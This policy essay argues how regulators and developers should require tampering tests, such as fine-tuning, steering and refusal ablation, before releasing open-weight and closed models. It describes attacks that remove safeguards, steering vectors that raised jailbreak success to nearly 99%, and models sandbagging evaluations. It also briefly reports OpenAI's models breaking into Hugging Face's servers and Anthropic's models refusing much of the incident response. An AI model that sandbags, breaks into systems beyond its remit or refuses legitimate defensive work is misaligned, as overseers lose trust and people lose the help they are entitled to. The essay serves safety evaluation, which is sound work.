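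Mistral released Large 4 in stages. It opened a preview through its own service on 6 October and published the weights about three weeks later. Staged release gives a developer time to discover misuse while it can still withdraw the model. But Mistral kept training Large 4 during those weeks, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%, so the public had tried a weaker model than the one whose weights Mistral published. A standard that gives credit for staged release should require developers to repeat the safety tests on the final weights.

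Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and invited customers to adapt it using their own data. The announcement gives scores on coding, science and office work for Ergo and other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. These benchmarks measure how useful a model is, and criminals would benefit from some of that usefulness, but they don't measure what either model could do after someone had trained it for harm.

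Openness has benefits for safety. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Those models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public it is "impossible to cut off access". He meant this as an advantage for businesses that had lost access to Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks in June, but it also means a developer can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

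Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose larger version was getting more than three million downloads a month.

### How much a release adds

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to the danger from models that people can already get. One way to estimate it is to compare scores on a dangerous task after attacking every model equally hard:

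$$\Delta = C(\text{new}) - \max_j C(j)$$

Here $C$ is a model's score after the attack and $j$ runs over the open-weight models already available. Suppose the new model scores 60 after an attack, while the best existing model scores 52 as released and 59 after the same attack. The new model appears to add 8 points if evaluators attack only the new model, but it adds 1 point if they attack both.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models. They note that this underestimates what the rivals could do, so it probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. They used the helpful-only version to represent what attackers might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up their requests. But the public couldn't use that version, and OpenAI can ban users or improve its filters, so a criminal could still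 gain something from an equally capable open model.

The answer also depends on the test. In Amazon's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo 63.3% to 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Ergo leads 65.4% to 58.6% on a private set of software tasks and finishes them in about a third less time. Speed and price can matter to an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, even if neither changes the model's best score.

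Mistral Large 4 also added little to what attackers could already do, at least as measured by the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws. Stock called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of the index puts it at 51%, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57%.

A small marginal risk isn't enough to justify a release, because each developer can compare its model with the one released before. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any clear jump. A standard therefore needs an absolute limit on risk as well as a comparison with earlier releases. The limit matters more now than when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The open model Ergo scored higher on Amazon's private tasks than GPT-5.5, a leading closed model of the previous generation,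 so developers can't assume that an open model is too weak to cause serious harm.

### Closed models differ in what outsiders can change

If users can only send prompts to a closed model, a successful attack on its internals doesn't show that the product is unsafe. A standard that blocked every closed model vulnerable to such attacks would stop many releases, even though no user could carry them out.

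Customers of a fine-tuning service can alter the model's weights, so evaluators should attack the model through the service itself, with its training data checks and output filters switched on. Attacking the weights directly would show what happens if those safeguards fail, but not whether they work. Casper and colleagues note that several published tampering attacks used such services.

Steering can create a similar problem even when the provider controls it and means no harm. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three older open-weight models to make them more useful, then attacked them with ordinary prompts. The attackers couldn't see or change the steering.

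One of the vectors made the models more compliant. The team built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. The other vector made the models answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily. For that one, the team found the average difference $u$ between activations with and without an instruction to use JSON, scaled to length 1. They then changed each activation $h$ to

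$$h' = h + (\bar z - h \cdot u)\,u$$

where $\bar z$ is how far activations extend along $u$, on average, when the prompt asks for JSON. If an activation extends 1 unit along $u$ and the average is 4, the formula adds 3 units. Refusal ablation is the same operation with the refusal direction in place of $u$ and $\bar z$ set to zero. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B and by 6 and 12 points in the other two models.

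Both kinds of steering made the models easier to jailbreak. With automated attacks that revised their prompts after each answer, success rates rose above 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%. Xiong and colleagues think steering makes the model less likely to refuse in the first few tokens, after which it tends to keep complying.

The compliance result isn't very surprising, since the team made that vector by reversing a refusal direction. The JSON result is more worrying because a company would have no obvious reason to expect a formatting change to affect safety. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Even so, providers should repeat their jailbreak tests whenever they add steering. Those tests need only black-box access to the steered model.

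If someone could plausibly steal a closed model's weights, evaluators should run the same attacks on it as they would on an open model. The developer should use the results mainly to decide how well to protect the weights, because releasing the model to ordinary users doesn't give them the weights.

### What the rules require now

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. The EU has the most specific rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, even if they release the weights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, provides the details. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act, and the Code's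 safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code comes closest to requiring internal attacks. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities with methods, such as fine-tuning, that reduce the risk of underestimating them or being deceived by sandbagging. Signatories must also match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a signatory would struggle to justify not testing it that way. Elsewhere, the Code requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. For a closed model that users can only prompt, the Code permits internal attacks but doesn't clearly require them.

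Under Appendix 3.4, developers have to give evaluation teams enough access to do their work, which can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, unless the developer's model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. None of the three appendices sets a minimum list of attacks.

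The Code also lists staged release as a possible safeguard. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes staged release as starting with registered users of an online service and widening access after successful monitoring. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand access to models and order recalls apply from 2 August 2026. A recall can stop a company from offering a model in Europe, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

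California's SB 53 is binding but much less specific. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights. The law lets developers choose their tests, so it permits white-box attacks but doesn't require them.

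New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. That would have covered fine-tuning, at least on paper. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, allows attacks on model internals but doesn't require them.

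Illinois's SB 315 also requires a public framework that must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that the bill adds an annual independent audit of compliance with the law. If a developer's framework promises only prompt tests, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran them even if no one attacked the model's internals.

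In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The guidance allows for testing that accounts for the changes people can make to a model once its weights are widely available.

On 1 August 2026, the White House finished its newer voluntary framework for government review of powerful models before release, but it isn't publicly known whether the framework asks for attacks on model internals. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations have asked the White House to publish it. Largely leaving out open-weight developers was a poor choice because they have the most to gain from clear rules about tampering.

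Companies' own policies give them similar freedom over outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

### Three ways to set the requirement

Some people would require internal attacks on every frontier model, so that testing wouldn't depend on the developer's view of who might attack the model. A company might test a model as a closed product, then add a fine-tuning service, publish the weights or lose them to a thief. Results from every model would also help researchers find out whether internal attacks predict later jailbreaks, which they can't do well with the few models tested so far. Evaluators could also routinely look for hidden abilities.

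Testing would have a high fixed cost, though, which would hurt small developers more than large ones. Much of the evidence would also be hard to use. Fine-tuning breaks the safeguards of nearly every model, so for a closed model without a fine-tuning service, regulators would mostly learn what they already expected. Companies might then treat the test as a formality.

A more selective rule would require internal attacks when the threat model or a jump in capability justifies them. Models with open weights or fine-tuning services would qualify because outsiders can carry out such attacks on them. Any other closed model would qualify if it were much better than its predecessor at dangerous tasks, if its weights were an attractive target for theft, or if evaluators suspected sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra would have met the capability condition because it solved more than twice as many of Irregular's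 hacking challenges as its predecessor did.

This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing, but if the developer decides when the conditions apply, it can describe a threat model that excludes inconvenient attacks. A trigger based on capability can also miss slow growth. If a rule requires new tests after a 10% improvement, a company could release five models, each 9% better than the last, without triggering it, even though the fifth would be 54% better than the original. Evaluators should therefore compare each new model with the last one they tested fully. They also can't trust the trigger if the model might be hiding its abilities, so they should choose some closed models at random for the full test.

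Others would keep attacks on model internals as optional research. Their best argument is that the methods are immature. Evaluators don't agree on which attacks to use, different attacks rank models differently, and a steering attack can fail just because someone picked the wrong layer. If regulators mandate a fixed list of attacks too early, developers will train their models to pass it, and researchers can update their methods much faster than lawmakers can update the list.

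These are good reasons not to treat one steering attack as proof that a closed model is safe if the attack fails, or dangerous if it succeeds. They are much weaker reasons to leave fine-tuning out of tests of open-weight models. Attackers won't wait for evaluators to agree on the best method, and OpenAI showed that a developer can get a useful answer with existing methods. If testing is voluntary, developers can also publish a high refusal rate and say nothing about tampered copies.

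The evidence best supports the selective rule, provided that open-weight models always qualify and that someone other than the developer can apply the conditions to closed models. The rule would also be easy to extend if internal attacks turn out to predict jailbreaks reliably.

### What a usable standard would specify

A standard should require a minimum set of attacks, including several kinds of fine-tuning and at least one method that needs no training. For open-weight models, it should also require training the model for specific dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did, because removing refusals shows only what the model can already do. Evaluators should choose some of the attacks themselves and not announce them in advance. A public body would need to update the set regularly.

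The computing budget for an evaluation should match what the expected attacker could spend. An amateur may have $100, while a criminal group or a government could spend millions. Testing at several budgets would show how much protection each safeguard provides. The standard should also set the number of attempts, based on how many a real attacker could make. Someone searching public software for flaws on their own computer could make 367 attempts, but making that many against a live network would risk alerting its owner.

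How much evaluators need to limit the ability a model loses in an attack depends on what the test measures. If they count how often the model complies with harmful requests, they need a limit like TamperBench's 10%, because otherwise a badly damaged model can look dangerous. They should measure the loss against the model as it was before the developer hardened it, so that a defence can't use up the allowance in advance. If they directly measure success at a dangerous task, they hardly need a limit, because a badly damaged model will fail the task.

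Each attack also needs a control. The unmodified model should get as many attempts as the attacked one, and evaluators should repeat training runs with different random seeds. To estimate marginal risk, they should attack the leading existing models in the same way. To do this, OpenAI would have had to repeat its work on three more models, making the test up to four times as expensive. Government institutes could reduce the cost by running the attacks on popular open models once and sharing the results.

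Public reports should give the attacks and settings tried, the budget, the best result, how much ability the model lost, and any access the developer refused. Exact training data and settings should go only to people who need to check the work. Wallace and colleagues published a general account of their method and kept the attacked weights private, which seems a sensible balance.

The consequences of a bad result should depend on how people can reach the model, and a single model may fall into more than one row of this table:

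| Route to the model | Internal attacks to require | What a bad result should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Removing refusals, then training for dangerous tasks | Keep the weights private, or retrain without the dangerous knowledge and test again |
| Fine-tuning or steering by customers | The same changes customers can make, with the provider's checks on | Restrict or suspend the service until the checks work |
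| Prompts only | Fine-tuning and steering after a large capability jump or signs of sandbagging | Revise the capability estimate and search harder for jailbreaks |
| Theft of the weights | The same attacks as for open weights | Strengthen security, and limit where copies of the weights are stored |

For open weights, "bad" should mean that the attacked model can do something too dangerous, either in absolute terms or compared with what is already available. The standard also has to say how certain evaluators must be. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is $p$, releasing a dangerous model costs society $D$, and withholding a safe one costs $d$. Release has the lower expected cost only if

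$$pD < (1-p)d, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{d}{D+d}$$

If $D$ is 99 times $d$, the developer should release the model only when the chance of danger is below 1%. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly and so reduce $D$ to 9 times $d$, the limit would be 10%. These numbers are invented, and no one can measure $D$ or $d$ precisely, but the limit should be stricter for a model that can't be withdrawn.

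Evaluators can apply this by comparing the top of a score's margin of error with the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50% and an attacked model scores 46%, give or take 5 points, its true score might be 51%. The developer should then keep the weights private until more testing narrows the range. Several of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had margins of a few points, so this comparison could easily determine whether a developer releases a model's weights.
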